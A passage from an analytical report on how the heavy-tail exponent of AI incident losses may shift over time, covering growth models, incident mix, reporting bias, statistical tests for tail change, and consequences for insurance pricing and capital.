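The two changes look almost the same at 100 times the threshold, where most of the data on large incidents would lie, but they differ by a factor of nearly five at a million times the threshold.

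A rise in the number of incidents also produces larger records without changing α. If n incidents a year exceed the threshold x₀, then on average one a year exceeds x₀ × n^(1/α). If n doubles every year and α stays at 1.17, this size grows by 81% a year, or about elevenfold in four years.

Trout and colleagues see "signs of thickening tails" in AI losses. They cite an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 and a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits in 2026. The tail may well be getting heavier, but incidents in their index also roughly double each year, and more draws from an unchanged distribution would also have produced larger losses.

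Cyber researchers have tried to measure these changes separately. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) used three databases of cyber losses and found that the number of malicious events had grown exponentially for two decades. It found no strong evidence that the distribution of losses had become more severe, although malicious losses in the largest database did shift upwards after 2018. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) models the frequency, scale and tail of large losses with separate equations, so each can vary with time and the kind of company affected.

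### Changes in growth, launches and response times

In the base case of the random-age model, deployments grow at μ = 1.0 a year with volatility σ = 0.5, and λ, the growth rate of launches plus the closure rate, is 1.2 a year. Changing one input at a time gives these exponents for footprints:

| Change | α | Chance of exceeding 100 × threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 1 in 220 |
| Growth slows to μ = 0.6 | 1.73 | about 1 in 2,900 |
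| λ falls to 0.8 | 0.82 | 1 in 44 |
| Volatility doubles to σ = 1.0 | 1.13 | about 1 in 180 |

When deployments grow more slowly, the size gap between old and new ones is smaller, so the tail gets thinner. When fewer new deployments arrive, or fewer old ones close, old, large deployments make up a bigger share of the total, so the tail gets heavier.

Rising volatility pulls α towards 1 from either side, as Malevergne, Saichev and Sornette (2010) show in *Zipf's law and maximum sustainable growth*. If μ equals λ, α is exactly 1 whatever the volatility. Doubling volatility makes the tail heavier in the base case, but with λ at 0.8 it raises α from 0.82 to 0.86 and makes the tail slightly thinner.

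Their model also lets the starting size of new firms grow over time. If new AI deployments start about 50% larger each year (a growth rate of 0.4), then a deployment growing at 1.0 outgrows the starting size by only 0.6 a year, and the exponent is 1.73, just as if growth had slowed. The whole size distribution still shifts up at a rate of 0.4 a year, so very large deployments can become more common in absolute terms while the tail gets thinner.

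Small differences between the growth rate of existing firms and the closure rate can change whether mean firm size is finite. Using published estimates for US firms, Malevergne, Saichev and Sornette let these rates differ by up to two percentage points a year, with volatility between 30% and 50%. The resulting values of the tail exponent α ranged from 0.7 to 1.3, and the mean is infinite when α is 1 or below.

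They also argue that α cannot stay above 1 in an economy that pays for its own growth, because investment in new firms would have to grow indefinitely faster than the existing firms that ultimately fund it. They think this is possible only in a temporary bubble. The base case has this imbalance, with λ at 1.2 and μ at 1.0. If the growth in AI launches is such a bubble, its end could push α below 1. However, the argument applies only partly to AI because it concerns capital, and a large technology company can fund AI launches from its other businesses for a long time.

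For a fixed set of services with no launches or closures, Fernholz derives the average gap between neighbouring ranks from two quantities: how volatile the services are relative to each other, and how far the growth of the leaders lags behind that of the whole market. If the volatilities are equal and independent, a Pareto tail with exponent α requires

α = 2 × (average lag of the leaders) / σ²

where the lag is in logarithmic growth per year. With σ = 0.5 and a lag of 0.15, α is 1.2. If the lag shrinks to 0.10, α falls to 0.8. Anything that helps leading AI services to hold on to their share, such as long contracts or exclusive data, would therefore make the tail heavier, provided that they still lose share on average.

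Response times affect α in the same way for harms that grow during an incident. If a harm doubles every day and people take two days on average to contain it, α is 0.72. Halving the average to one day doubles α to 1.44. The chance that the harm reaches 1,024 times its starting size then falls from 1 in 148 to about 1 in 22,000.

But if the harm also starts to double every 12 hours, α returns to 0.72. The exponent is a ratio of two rates, so speeding up both by the same factor leaves it unchanged and only makes incidents end sooner. Automated attacks and automated defences could offset each other in this way, and the change would not be visible in the final severities.

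### A tail that is still forming

The exponent can also appear to change while every growth rate stays constant. Under pure Gibrat growth, sizes follow a lognormal distribution that widens over time, so its slope at any fixed multiple of the median flattens. The table shows this for services that all started at the same size, with an annual volatility of 1.0.

| Years of growth | Standard deviation of log size | Chance of exceeding 100 × median | Slope there, read as α |
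|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 1 in 485,000 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 in 94 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 in 16 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 in 8 | 0.41 |

Someone who fitted a Pareto tail every few years would report that the tail was getting dangerously heavy, even though the distribution never had a Pareto tail.

Random ages do produce a true Pareto tail, but a young industry has only the lower part of it, and the missing giants make the tail look too thin. Suppose that every deployment grows steadily at μ = 1 and that λ is 0.8, so the true α is 0.8. Someone who applied the Hill estimator to all deployments would get these results:

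| Age of the industry | Largest size, in multiples of the start | Estimated α |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 7.4 | 1.34 |
| 4 years | 55 | 0.93 |
| 8 years | about 3,000 | 0.81 |

The estimate falls by 40% in six years, although only the industry's age changed. Malevergne, Saichev and Sornette point out that the two effects can also offset each other. An economy with α below 1 may show an exponent close to 1 because it is young.

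With volatile growth, the boundary between the Pareto tail and the faster decline beyond it is blurred. In their formula it advances by a factor of about 2.7 in a time of

1 / √((μ − σ²/2)² + 2σ²λ)

For US firms, this time is estimated at 5 to 12 years. In the base case it is about ten months, so the tail extends by a factor of ten every two years, reaching roughly 100 times the starting size after four years and 10,000 times after eight. Consumer chatbots have been popular for about four years, so if the base case were right, the tail of their footprints would be long enough to fit but would still lack the sizes that matter most.

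### How long a change takes to reach the largest sizes

Suppose now that a full Pareto tail exists and the growth rate changes. In the steady-growth case, deployments grew at μ₁ until τ years ago and have grown at μ₂ since then, while λ stayed the same.

A deployment younger than τ years has known only the new rate. At age a its size is e^(μ₂a) times its starting size, so sizes up to e^(μ₂τ) follow the new exponent:

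Pr(X > x) = x^(−λ/μ₂)

An older deployment grew at μ₁ until the change and at μ₂ afterwards, which gives it a size of e^(μ₂τ + μ₁(a−τ)). Solving for a and substituting it into e^(−λa) gives, for larger sizes,

Pr(X > x) = e^(−λτ) × (x / e^(μ₂τ))^(−λ/μ₁)

The tail has a break at e^(μ₂τ), with the new slope below that size and the old slope above it. Above the break, the change has so far altered only the tail's scale.

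Take a slowdown from μ₁ = 1.0 to μ₂ = 0.6 with λ = 1.2. Without volatility, α should rise from 1.2 to 2.0.

| Years since the slowdown | New slope holds up to this multiple of the starting size | Chance of exceeding 100 × the starting size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 in 251 |
| 2 | 3.3 | about 1 in 660 |
| 5 | 20 | about 1 in 2,800 |
| 8 | 122 | 1 in 10,000 |

The break moves outwards at the new growth rate, so an acceleration spreads through the tail faster than a slowdown. If growth rose from 0.6 to 1.0 instead, the heavier tail would reach 100 times the starting size in 4.6 years, compared with 7.7 years for the thinner tail after a slowdown to 0.6. A change in launches also affects the smallest sizes first, because it takes τ years to alter the number of deployments that are τ years old.

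Economists ran into this problem with incomes. In *The Dynamics of Inequality*, Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues (2016) asked whether random growth could explain why the gap between top US incomes and the rest widened so quickly. They estimated that the tail exponent of US incomes fell from about 2.6 in 1973 to 1.5 in 2012. This implies that, among people above a high income threshold, the share earning more than ten times that threshold rose from about 1 in 370 to 1 in 33.

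They measured the distance between the current distribution and its eventual steady state by adding up the absolute differences between the two densities. This distance eventually shrinks exponentially, at a rate r. Without a floor,

r = λ

where λ for incomes is the rate at which people retire and new workers replace them. With a floor, and with typical log growth m below zero,

r = λ + m²/(2σ²)

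If the floor is the only stabilising condition, λ is zero and r is σ²α²/8, so heavier tails settle more slowly. At σ = 0.5 a year, the distance takes 11 years to halve when α = 1.4 and 22 years when α = 1.

These rates describe the distribution as a whole, and the tail is slower. Gabaix and colleagues showed this by following the average of X^s, which depends more on the largest values as s increases. Without a floor it converges at the rate

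r(s) = λ − (μ − σ²/2)s − (σ²/2)s²

This is zero at s = α, because setting it to zero gives the quadratic that determines α. The closer s is to α, the longer the average takes to settle. The slope at the end of the tail never finishes adjusting.

With working lives of 30 years, the half-life is about 20 years for the income distribution as a whole and about 40 years for the mean. It approaches 100 years for the averages that depend most on top incomes. When Gabaix and colleagues simulated a rise in income volatility since 1973, the slope of the tail did not change at first. They concluded that the standard model "fails spectacularly", although the gap between the model and the data was smaller when they used wages alone. Adding sudden jumps in income slowed the tail's adjustment further.

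AI deployments turn over much faster than careers do. In the base case, the turnover rate λ is 1.2 a year, compared with 1/30 for incomes, so the distribution as a whole has a half-life of seven months. The half-life is 3.5 years for the mean footprint and eight years for the average of X^1.1. The objection that ruled out the model for incomes is therefore weaker for AI, but it still applies to the largest deployments.

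### Two ways to change the tail quickly

Gabaix and colleagues proposed two remedies, both of which violate Gibrat's law. In the first, some people's incomes grow very rapidly for a time, then return to ordinary growth. The rapid period lasts six years on average in their main simulation. Raising the fast group's growth advantage from 5 to 13 percentage points a year reproduced the observed rise in inequality.

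For AI, suppose that some deployments grow at 2.0 a year and leave this fast phase at a rate of 1.0 a year, while the rest grow slowly. A deployment stops being a young fast grower when it leaves the phase or closes, and new launches keep diluting the group, so with steady growth

α = (1.2 + 1.0) / 2.0 = 1.1

If the fast rate rises to 3.0, α falls to 0.73, and the new slope takes about 18 months to extend to sizes 100 times the starting size.

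This remedy seems to suit AI fairly well. The largest model families on Hugging Face grew quickly and then slowed, and Bhandari and colleagues found that models differed persistently in how popular they became. But nobody appears to have measured how many deployments go through a phase of fast growth or how long it lasts, and α depends heavily on both the growth rate during that phase and the rate at which deployments leave it.

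The other remedy is growth that depends on size. In this version, a person's income is their skill raised to a power χ, which is the same for everyone. When χ rises, the highest incomes grow by the largest percentage, and α immediately falls in proportion. Gabaix and colleagues suggest that χ could rise if technology lets the most talented managers run larger companies. They also cite evidence that top incomes rise more than others in good years and fall more in bad ones.

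For AI severity, b is a close counterpart to χ. It is the power that links the harm in an incident to the footprint. If large services have better safeguards, b might be 0.8, which would put the base-case severity exponent at 1.46. If attackers then find a way around those safeguards, b could return to 1. The exponent would fall to 1.17 even if no deployment grew, and the chance that an incident exceeds 100 times the threshold would rise from about 1 in 830 to about 1 in 220.

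Harms that spread during an incident can change just as suddenly. How far a scam spreads if it begins today depends on current response times, however slow they were last year. The severity exponent of such incidents could therefore shift within days or weeks, while the footprint exponent takes years to change.

### A changing mix of incidents

Each kind of AI incident could have its own α, so the overall tail could change simply because one kind became more common. In the June 2026 export that Giudici and colleagues analysed, the tracker assigned 567 of 1,498 incidents to malicious actors, 314 to failures and limitations of AI systems, 243 to discrimination and toxicity, and 196 to misinformation.

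Suppose that 99% of incidents have α = 1.5 and the other 1% have α = 0.8, with the same threshold. The rarer kind accounts for most incidents above the size at which

0.01 × x^(−0.8) = 0.99 × x^(−1.5)

which gives x = 99^(1/0.7), or about 700 times the threshold. If its share rises to 10%, the crossover falls to 9^(1/0.7), or about 23 times the threshold.

| Share of incidents with α = 0.8 | Heavy kind dominates above | More than 100 × threshold | More than 10,000 × threshold | Slope at 100 × threshold |
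|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 × threshold | about 1 in 810 | about 1 in 137,000 | 1.36 |
| 10% | 23 × threshold | about 1 in 290 | about 1 in 16,000 | 0.98 |

Neither kind of incident has changed. The exponent was always 0.8 far enough out in the tail, but a researcher with few incidents above 700 times the threshold would have had little chance of detecting it. The shift can also happen quickly. If the heavy-tailed kind doubles every year relative to the other, its share of incidents grows from 1% to 10% in about three and a half years.

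Cyber insurance has seen this kind of change. Risk & Insurance's *Large Cyber Claims Dominate* describes a study by the insurer AXA XL, which found that ransomware had overtaken data breaches as the leading cause of large losses by 2019 and accounted for more than half of such claims. Ransomware drove a steady increase in the severity of large claims over the decade, while other data breaches became somewhat less severe.

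In *From ransoms to ruin*, Ramjee and Leverett (2025) found that ransom payments followed different distributions for different strains of ransomware. They cite earlier work by Leverett and others, who thought that ransom payments as a whole fit a power law because they combine many such distributions. If so, the exponent could shift whenever one gang shuts down and another takes its place. Ramjee and Leverett compare attackers and defenders to predators and prey, which continually adapt to each other, so they would not expect the mix of strains to settle.

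Estimating a separate α for each kind is difficult even with thousands of events. Eling and colleagues distinguished malicious losses from negligent ones, such as system errors and accidental disclosures. In one database, α was 0.90 for malicious losses and 0.64 for negligent ones. In another, which covers only losses above $100,000, negligent losses had the higher α, at 1.15 compared with 0.97 for malicious ones. The 95% intervals overlap in both databases, partly because each estimate relies on fewer than 100 losses in the tail.

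Eling and colleagues also describe the trends inconsistently. In their introduction, they write that α was falling for malicious events and stable or rising for negligent ones. In their results section, they report nearly the opposite, with α falling most clearly for the number of records exposed by negligence after 2016. These figures are therefore a poor basis for predicting whether α will rise or fall for AI incidents.

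### Limits that bend the tail

A harm cannot affect more people than it can reach. As it approaches that limit it runs out of new victims, so its growth slows. In the standard model of this, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of potential victims who remain. If M is the limit and x the current harm, the ratio x/(M − x) still grows exponentially until somebody stops the harm, and the slope of the survival function at x is

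α / (1 − x/M)

With α = 0.72, the slope is 0.80 at a tenth of the limit, 1.44 at half and 7.2 at nine-tenths, so the tail looks straight over most of its range and then drops steeply.

Limits can change, and when they rise, the upper part of the tail straightens. If a harm starts with one user and can spread only within a service of 1 million users, the chance that it affects more than 900,000 people is about 1 in 100,000. If the service grows to 10 million users, the chance rises to about 1 in 21,000, although α is 0.72 in both cases. In Eling and colleagues' data, the numbers of exposed records generally had heavier tails than financial losses. They give a similar explanation, that devices can store more and more data, so each breach can expose more records.

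The number of people an incident can affect has a nearly fixed limit, while the money that AI agents control could keep growing for a long time. The tail for people affected might therefore start to fall off faster at a fixed size, while the tail for dollar losses keeps extending.

### Which way will the exponent for AI move?

The causes push in both directions, and they take effect at different speeds.

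| Change | Effect on the tail | When it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments grow faster | Heavier | Over years, starting with small sizes |
| Launches or closures speed up | Thinner | Over years, starting with small sizes |
| The industry gets older | Looks heavier, with no change in the underlying α | Gradually |
| Harms spread faster during incidents | Heavier | In the next incidents |
| People detect and stop harms sooner | Thinner | In the next incidents |
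| Harm rises more steeply with footprint | Heavier | In the next incidents |
| A heavy-tailed kind of incident becomes more common | Heavier over the observed range | As fast as the mix changes |
| Harms can reach more people or assets | Heavier near the old limit | In the next incidents |

More rows lead to a heavier tail than to a thinner one, but that means little, because each effect depends on how far the rates move. If the AI boom cooled, footprint growth and launches would probably both slow. If both rates halved from the base case, to μ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, α would be 1.16, almost the same as before. If μ fell only to 0.8 while λ fell to 0.6, α would be 0.78. If μ fell to 0.5 and λ only to 0.9, α would be 1.57. All three are reasonable descriptions of a cooling market, and the chance that a deployment exceeds 100 times the threshold ranges across them from about 1 in 36 to about 1 in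 1,400.

Gibrat's law doesn't help in choosing among them, because it doesn't restrict how fast deployments grow or how their growth changes from year to year.

There is very little direct evidence on severity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) weights autonomous-vehicle incidents by their severity ratings and sums the weights by month. The number of incidents had stabilised, but the weighted total showed a slight upward trend (p = 0.078), which might mean that incidents were becoming more serious. However, 96% of the incidents were rated negligible or minor, and only three were rated substantial. Three incidents are too few to estimate a tail exponent, let alone compare it between years.

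## Detecting a changing exponent and forecasting with one

Trout and colleagues infer that the tail of AI losses may be thickening because the largest losses seem to be growing. Their examples start with Air Canada's invented refund policy in 2022. They then list a 2025 court case between the solar company Wolf River Electric and Google, whose AI search feature allegedly made up claims that cost Wolf River tens of millions of dollars in contracts. For 2026, they list cases about AI systems practising law without authorisation, and wrongful-death suits that they think could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

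### Why records rise anyway

The typical largest of n losses grows as n^(1/α), even if α never changes. If α is 1 and the number of incidents doubles every year, the largest annual loss typically doubles too.

If 100 incidents a year exceed the threshold, a fall in α from 1.2 to 1.0 would raise the typical largest loss from about 46 to 100 times the threshold. With α still at 1.2, an increase from 100 to 251 incidents a year would have the same effect, and that increase would take 16 months if the number of incidents doubled every year.

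The largest loss in a single year is also very noisy. If α = 1 and the number of incidents has doubled since last year, this year's largest loss has a one in ten chance of being more than 18 times last year's, and a one in ten chance of being less than a quarter of it.

The examples leave out larger losses from the same years, such as the $25.6 million scam mentioned in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which was in the news in 2024. Omitting that scam makes losses seem to leap from one passenger's refund to tens of millions of dollars in three years, when the fuller record shows little sign of a rise between 2024 and 2025. The amounts also differ in kind, since a court ordered Air Canada to pay, Wolf River's figure is a plaintiff's claim, and the wrongful-death figures are guesses about future settlements.

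Trout and colleagues could still be right about how the tail will change. They report that AI capabilities are improving faster than reliability, and that the length of tasks agents can finish alone doubles roughly every four months. An agent that works unsupervised for longer has more time to do damage before anyone checks on it, which would lower α if the damage compounds. They also cite Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser when their safeguards are off. One attack with such a model might reach far more victims than earlier attacks.

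This argument is about future losses, so past losses can't refute it. But greater capability could also multiply the harm from every incident by the same factor, which would raise record losses without changing α.

### When only the reporting changes

If the chance that an incident of severity s gets recorded is proportional to s^c, the measured exponent is α − c. A constant c doesn't distort comparisons over time, because it lowers the estimates for both periods equally. Mengesha and colleagues similarly argue that trends in incident counts are more reliable than levels as long as the biases are stable.

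When c changes, the measured exponent changes even if the true exponent α does not. With a true α of 1.2, a rise in c from 0 to 0.2 lowers the measured exponent to 1.0. At a c of 0.2, an incident ten times as severe is only 58% more likely to enter the record. Journalists could easily cause a shift of that size by losing interest in routine chatbot errors while still covering deaths. Better reporting of small incidents would have the opposite effect and make the tail look thinner.

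New laws may also change the record. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act require incident reports. According to Mengesha and colleagues, they apply to only a handful of frontier developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events. Large incidents should therefore become better documented than small ones. But neither law requires anyone to publish the reports, so the public databases may not change.

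Suppose researchers do get access, and their records contain 20% of incidents of every size before the law and also every incident above 1,000 times the threshold afterwards. If α is 1.2 throughout, the recorded share above that size rises from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 800. Calculating α from that share alone would then give 0.97. The Hill estimator would give 1.19, because it averages over all incidents above the threshold and very few are that large. The law could therefore seem to have thickened the tail a lot or hardly at all, depending on the method.

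If we know what fraction of incidents a record captures, we can limit the size of this error. US aviation authorities receive reports of an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Even if every missing collision were minor, the share of recorded collisions above any given size would be at most 1/0.91, or about 1.1, times the true share. If a record captures only one incident in five, the recorded share could be up to five times the true share.

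Settlement delays can bias the most recent years in the other direction. Albrecher and Beirlant point out that larger insurance claims tend to take longer to settle, so the final cost of many recent large losses is still unknown. AI lawsuits probably have the same problem. A fair comparison would use the figures available a fixed time after each period ended, such as two years.

### Testing for a real change

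If the date of a possible change is known, such as the release of a new kind of agent, the simplest test fits α separately before and after it. With k₁ and k₂ tail events in the two periods, the difference in standard errors is

z = (α₁ − α₂) / √(α₁²/k₁ + α₂²/k₂)

and a z beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance.

Often nobody knows the date of a change. A researcher who tries every possible date will probably find one that seems to divide a thin tail from a heavy one, even in data where nothing changed. Quintos, Fan and Phillips (2001), in *Structural Change Tests in Tail Behaviour and the Asian Crisis*, worked out how much stricter the test has to be to account for this search. They applied it to stock prices in Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia around July 1997, when the three countries stopped pegging their currencies to the dollar.

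One of the tests re-estimates α as each new observation arrives, while keeping all the old ones. It can detect a tail that gets heavier but not one that gets thinner, because huge early losses stay among the largest in the sample. It could therefore miss the effect of an AI safety measure that worked. The other two tests, which use a moving window or compare the data before and after each date, can detect a change in either direction.

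Quintos and colleagues also prove that a single fit to data from both periods converges to the smaller α. So a fit to ten years of AI incidents could describe the worst few years instead of the present.

Gradual changes need a different test. De Haan and Zhou (2020), in *Trends in Extreme Value Indices*, estimate 1/α in successive short windows and add up the results. If α is constant, the running total rises in a straight line, and the test measures the largest departure from that line. For daily losses on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, they rejected a constant α over 1963–2012 but not over 1988–2012. Kim and Lee (2009), in *Test for tail index change in stationary time series*, also use cumulative sums to test for a change in α.

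### Separating the exponent from the scale

An increase in large losses could come from a larger scale, more incidents or a smaller α. *Statistics for Heteroscedastic Time Series Extremes* (Bücher and Jennessen, 2022) builds on a 2016 model by Einmahl, de Haan and Zhou in which extreme events become more or less common over time while α stays fixed. Researchers set one high threshold for the whole period and check whether the events above it are spread evenly over time. An uneven spread shows that the frequency of large events has changed, but it is not evidence of a change in α.

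Counting incidents above a second threshold helps to distinguish a fall in α from a rise in the overall number of incidents. If α is constant, the number of incidents above $1 million and the number above $100 million should grow by the same factor. If the first number doubles while the second grows fivefold, the share of incidents above $1 million that also exceed $100 million has risen by a factor of 2.5, and α has fallen by ln 2.5 / ln 100, or about 0.2.

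Changes in scale can also distort estimates from methods that track α. Li and Peng (2026), in *Time-Varying Tails*, simulated 9,000 losses with a constant α of 4 and doubled their sizes for a tenth of the period. One estimator, which adjusted its threshold from date to date, gave an α of about 6.7 around the doubling. Estimates from their own method, which uses a single threshold within each window, stayed between about 3.6 and 4.5.

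They then studied S&P 500 losses on 9,179 trading days from 1990 to 2026. A standard rolling estimate of α ranged from 4.2 down to 1.3, which looks like a drastic change. Their estimator gave a narrower range, from 4.5 to 2.4, and the variation was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). When they first removed changes in volatility, however, they could reject a constant α (p ≤ 0.02). Even with 36 years of daily data, the test result depended on whether they adjusted for volatility.

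Large stock losses come in bunches, and ten losses from one crash provide less information than ten separate ones. Incidents that share a faulty AI model would have the same problem. If large incidents come in groups of four and each group behaves like one event, a test for a changing exponent needs about four times as many incidents as it would if they were independent.

A change in the mix of incidents can also look like a change in α. Researchers can allow for this by letting α depend on the kind of system as well as the date. Albrecher and Beirlant describe methods of this type, which insurers have used to show that claims with longer development times have heavier tails.

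### How many incidents a test needs

For an equal number of tail events k in each period, distinguishing an α of 1.2 from 1.0 at two standard errors requires

k = 4 × (1.2² + 1.0²) / 0.2² = 244

With 244 events in each period, the test would miss a real change of this size about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 480 events in each period.

| Tail events in each period | Fall from α = 1.2 that a test would detect 80% of the time |
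|---|---|
| 50 | to 0.69 |
| 100 | to 0.81 |
| 250 | to 0.93 |
| 480 | to 1.00 |
| 1,000 | to 1.06 |

If the tail is the most severe tenth of incidents, getting 480 tail events in each period requires 4,800 incidents with measured severities per period. The AI Incident Database has about 1,600 incidents in total, and most have no measured severity.

Detecting a change in the exponent takes even more data when the date of the change is unknown. If the exponent falls from 1.2 to 1.0 halfway through the record, de Haan and Zhou's test needs roughly 890 tail events in total to have an even chance of detecting the fall, compared with about 490 when the date is known.

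Cyber researchers have come closer to having enough data. In the 619 large breaches that Wheatley and colleagues studied, α fell from 0.57 to 0.37. If the fall was steady and each half of the period had about 310 breaches, the halves' average exponents, 0.52 and 0.42, would differ by about 2.6 standard errors. That is reasonably strong evidence of a fall, though the calculation ignores the fact that they also had to estimate the maximum breach size. Edwards and colleagues found no trend in US breaches. Henderson and colleagues pooled their claims from 2020 to 2024 into one fit, so their result provides no evidence of a trend.

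### What a wrong exponent costs

Even a fall in the exponent from 1.2 to 1.0 makes an incident more than 1,000 times the threshold about four times as likely. If 100 incidents a year exceed the threshold, the average wait for one that large falls from 40 years to 10.

At that rate, collecting 480 tail events after the change would take almost five years, and an insurer that waited for statistical proof would be using the wrong exponent until then.

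The effect on premiums depends on which part of a loss the insurer covers. Reinsurers often cover a layer, such as the part of each loss between $100 million and $1 billion. Albrecher and Beirlant give the expected payment per loss as the area under the survival function between the two limits. The table uses this to calculate the expected payment per incident above $1 million, where losses have a Pareto tail.

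| Layer | α = 1.2 | α = 1.0 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | $1.8 million | $2.3 million | 1.2× |
| $10 million to $100 million | $1.2 million | $2.3 million | 2.0× |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $0.73 million | $2.3 million | 3.1× |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $0.46 million | $2.3 million | 5.0× |

An insurer that covers only the bottom layer could misestimate α and survive. If it made the same error in the top layer, it would charge a fifth of the correct premium.

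Capital requirements also rise as α falls. If ten incidents a year exceed $1 million, the loss exceeded once in 200 years is about $560 million at α = 1.2 and $2 billion at α = 1.0.

Selling more policies normally makes an insurer safer because good and bad luck average out, but not when α is below 1. The typical total of n independent losses then grows as n^(1/α). At Henderson and colleagues' cyber exponent of 0.74, ten times as many losses typically total about 22 times as much, while premiums would grow only tenfold. This is the situation Trout and colleagues fear, in which each new policy adds more catastrophe risk than premium.

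Insurers do cover risks with tails close to this. Albrecher and Beirlant describe marine liability data in which α is between about 0.9 and 1.25, so the mean loss may not exist. Insurers typically pass the tail to reinsurers for a negotiated premium.

### Small incidents as a warning

A rise in small AI incidents would warn of a catastrophe if the whole distribution shifted, but not necessarily if α fell. Of every 100 incidents above the threshold, about 94 are less than ten times the threshold when α = 1.2, and 90 are when α = 1.0. If α fell from 1.2 to 1.0 and the total number of incidents stayed the same, there would be slightly fewer small incidents, while incidents more than 1,000 times the threshold would become about four times as common.

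The proportion of severe incidents is more informative than the number of small ones. Trout and colleagues describe a US project that has pooled malpractice claims against anaesthetists for decades. Death and permanent brain damage accounted for 56% of the claims in the 1970s and 32% by the 1990s. Over a similar period, the average payment per claim rose, so someone who looked only at payments might have concluded that anaesthesia was becoming more dangerous.

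Whatever the value of α, small incidents are also useful for finding faults that could cause larger ones. A bug that deletes one customer's files may be worth fixing because it could delete everyone's.

### Forecasting when α is uncertain

A forecaster who can't choose between two exponents should average the probabilities they give. With equal weight on 1.0 and 1.2, the chance that an incident exceeds 1,000 times the threshold is about 1 in 1,600. At a million times the threshold, the smaller exponent accounts for 94% of the averaged probability. The forecast for the worst events therefore depends mostly on the smallest exponent the forecaster still considers plausible, and ruling that value out would take far more data than anyone has on AI incidents.

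Keeping the scale up to date may be more useful. When Li and Peng updated both the threshold and α over time, the share of days in the 2008–2009 crisis with losses above a supposed 1-in-100 limit fell from 10.7% to 4.8%, which was still almost five times what it should have been. Most of the movement in their risk estimates came from the threshold, which takes far fewer events to estimate than α does.

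Scenario models avoid extrapolating from a tail. An insurer might list the 2,000 customers who depend on one AI provider, estimate that an outage costs each of them $50,000 a day, and conclude that a three-day outage would cost $300 million. This approach can include failures that have never happened, and it shows which customers would make claims together. But it doesn't give a probability, and the results depend heavily on the modeller. According to Henderson and colleagues, earlier scenarios for extreme cyberattacks produced loss estimates ranging from 0.2% to 2% of GDP.

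Expert judgment can supply the missing probability. Albrecher and Beirlant note that insurers sometimes have to price a risk with no past losses. Trout and colleagues cite nuclear power as a success. Insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which a later study found to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report from the same period had estimated one per 20,000. However, this is only one case, and it reflects well on insurers.

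An insurer's most reliable protection is a cap on what it has to pay. If it sells 2,000 policies that each pay at most $5 million for AI losses in a year, it can't lose more than $10 billion that year, whatever α is. It could lower that maximum by capping the total payout from any one event or by excluding failures at the model provider, which Trout and colleagues recommend for now.

A cap on payouts doesn't limit the harm. Physical limits sometimes do: Albrecher and Beirlant estimate that annual flood losses in Germany can't exceed 0.28% of the value of the country's buildings. AI losses have no obvious physical limit, and Wheatley and colleagues' estimated maximum for data breaches turned out to be several times too low. Losses above an insurer's cap fall on the victims, the companies responsible or the government. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for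 AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above it. If losses have a Pareto tail from $1 million upwards, a fall in α from 1.2 to 1.0 would make an incident above $50 billion almost nine times as likely.
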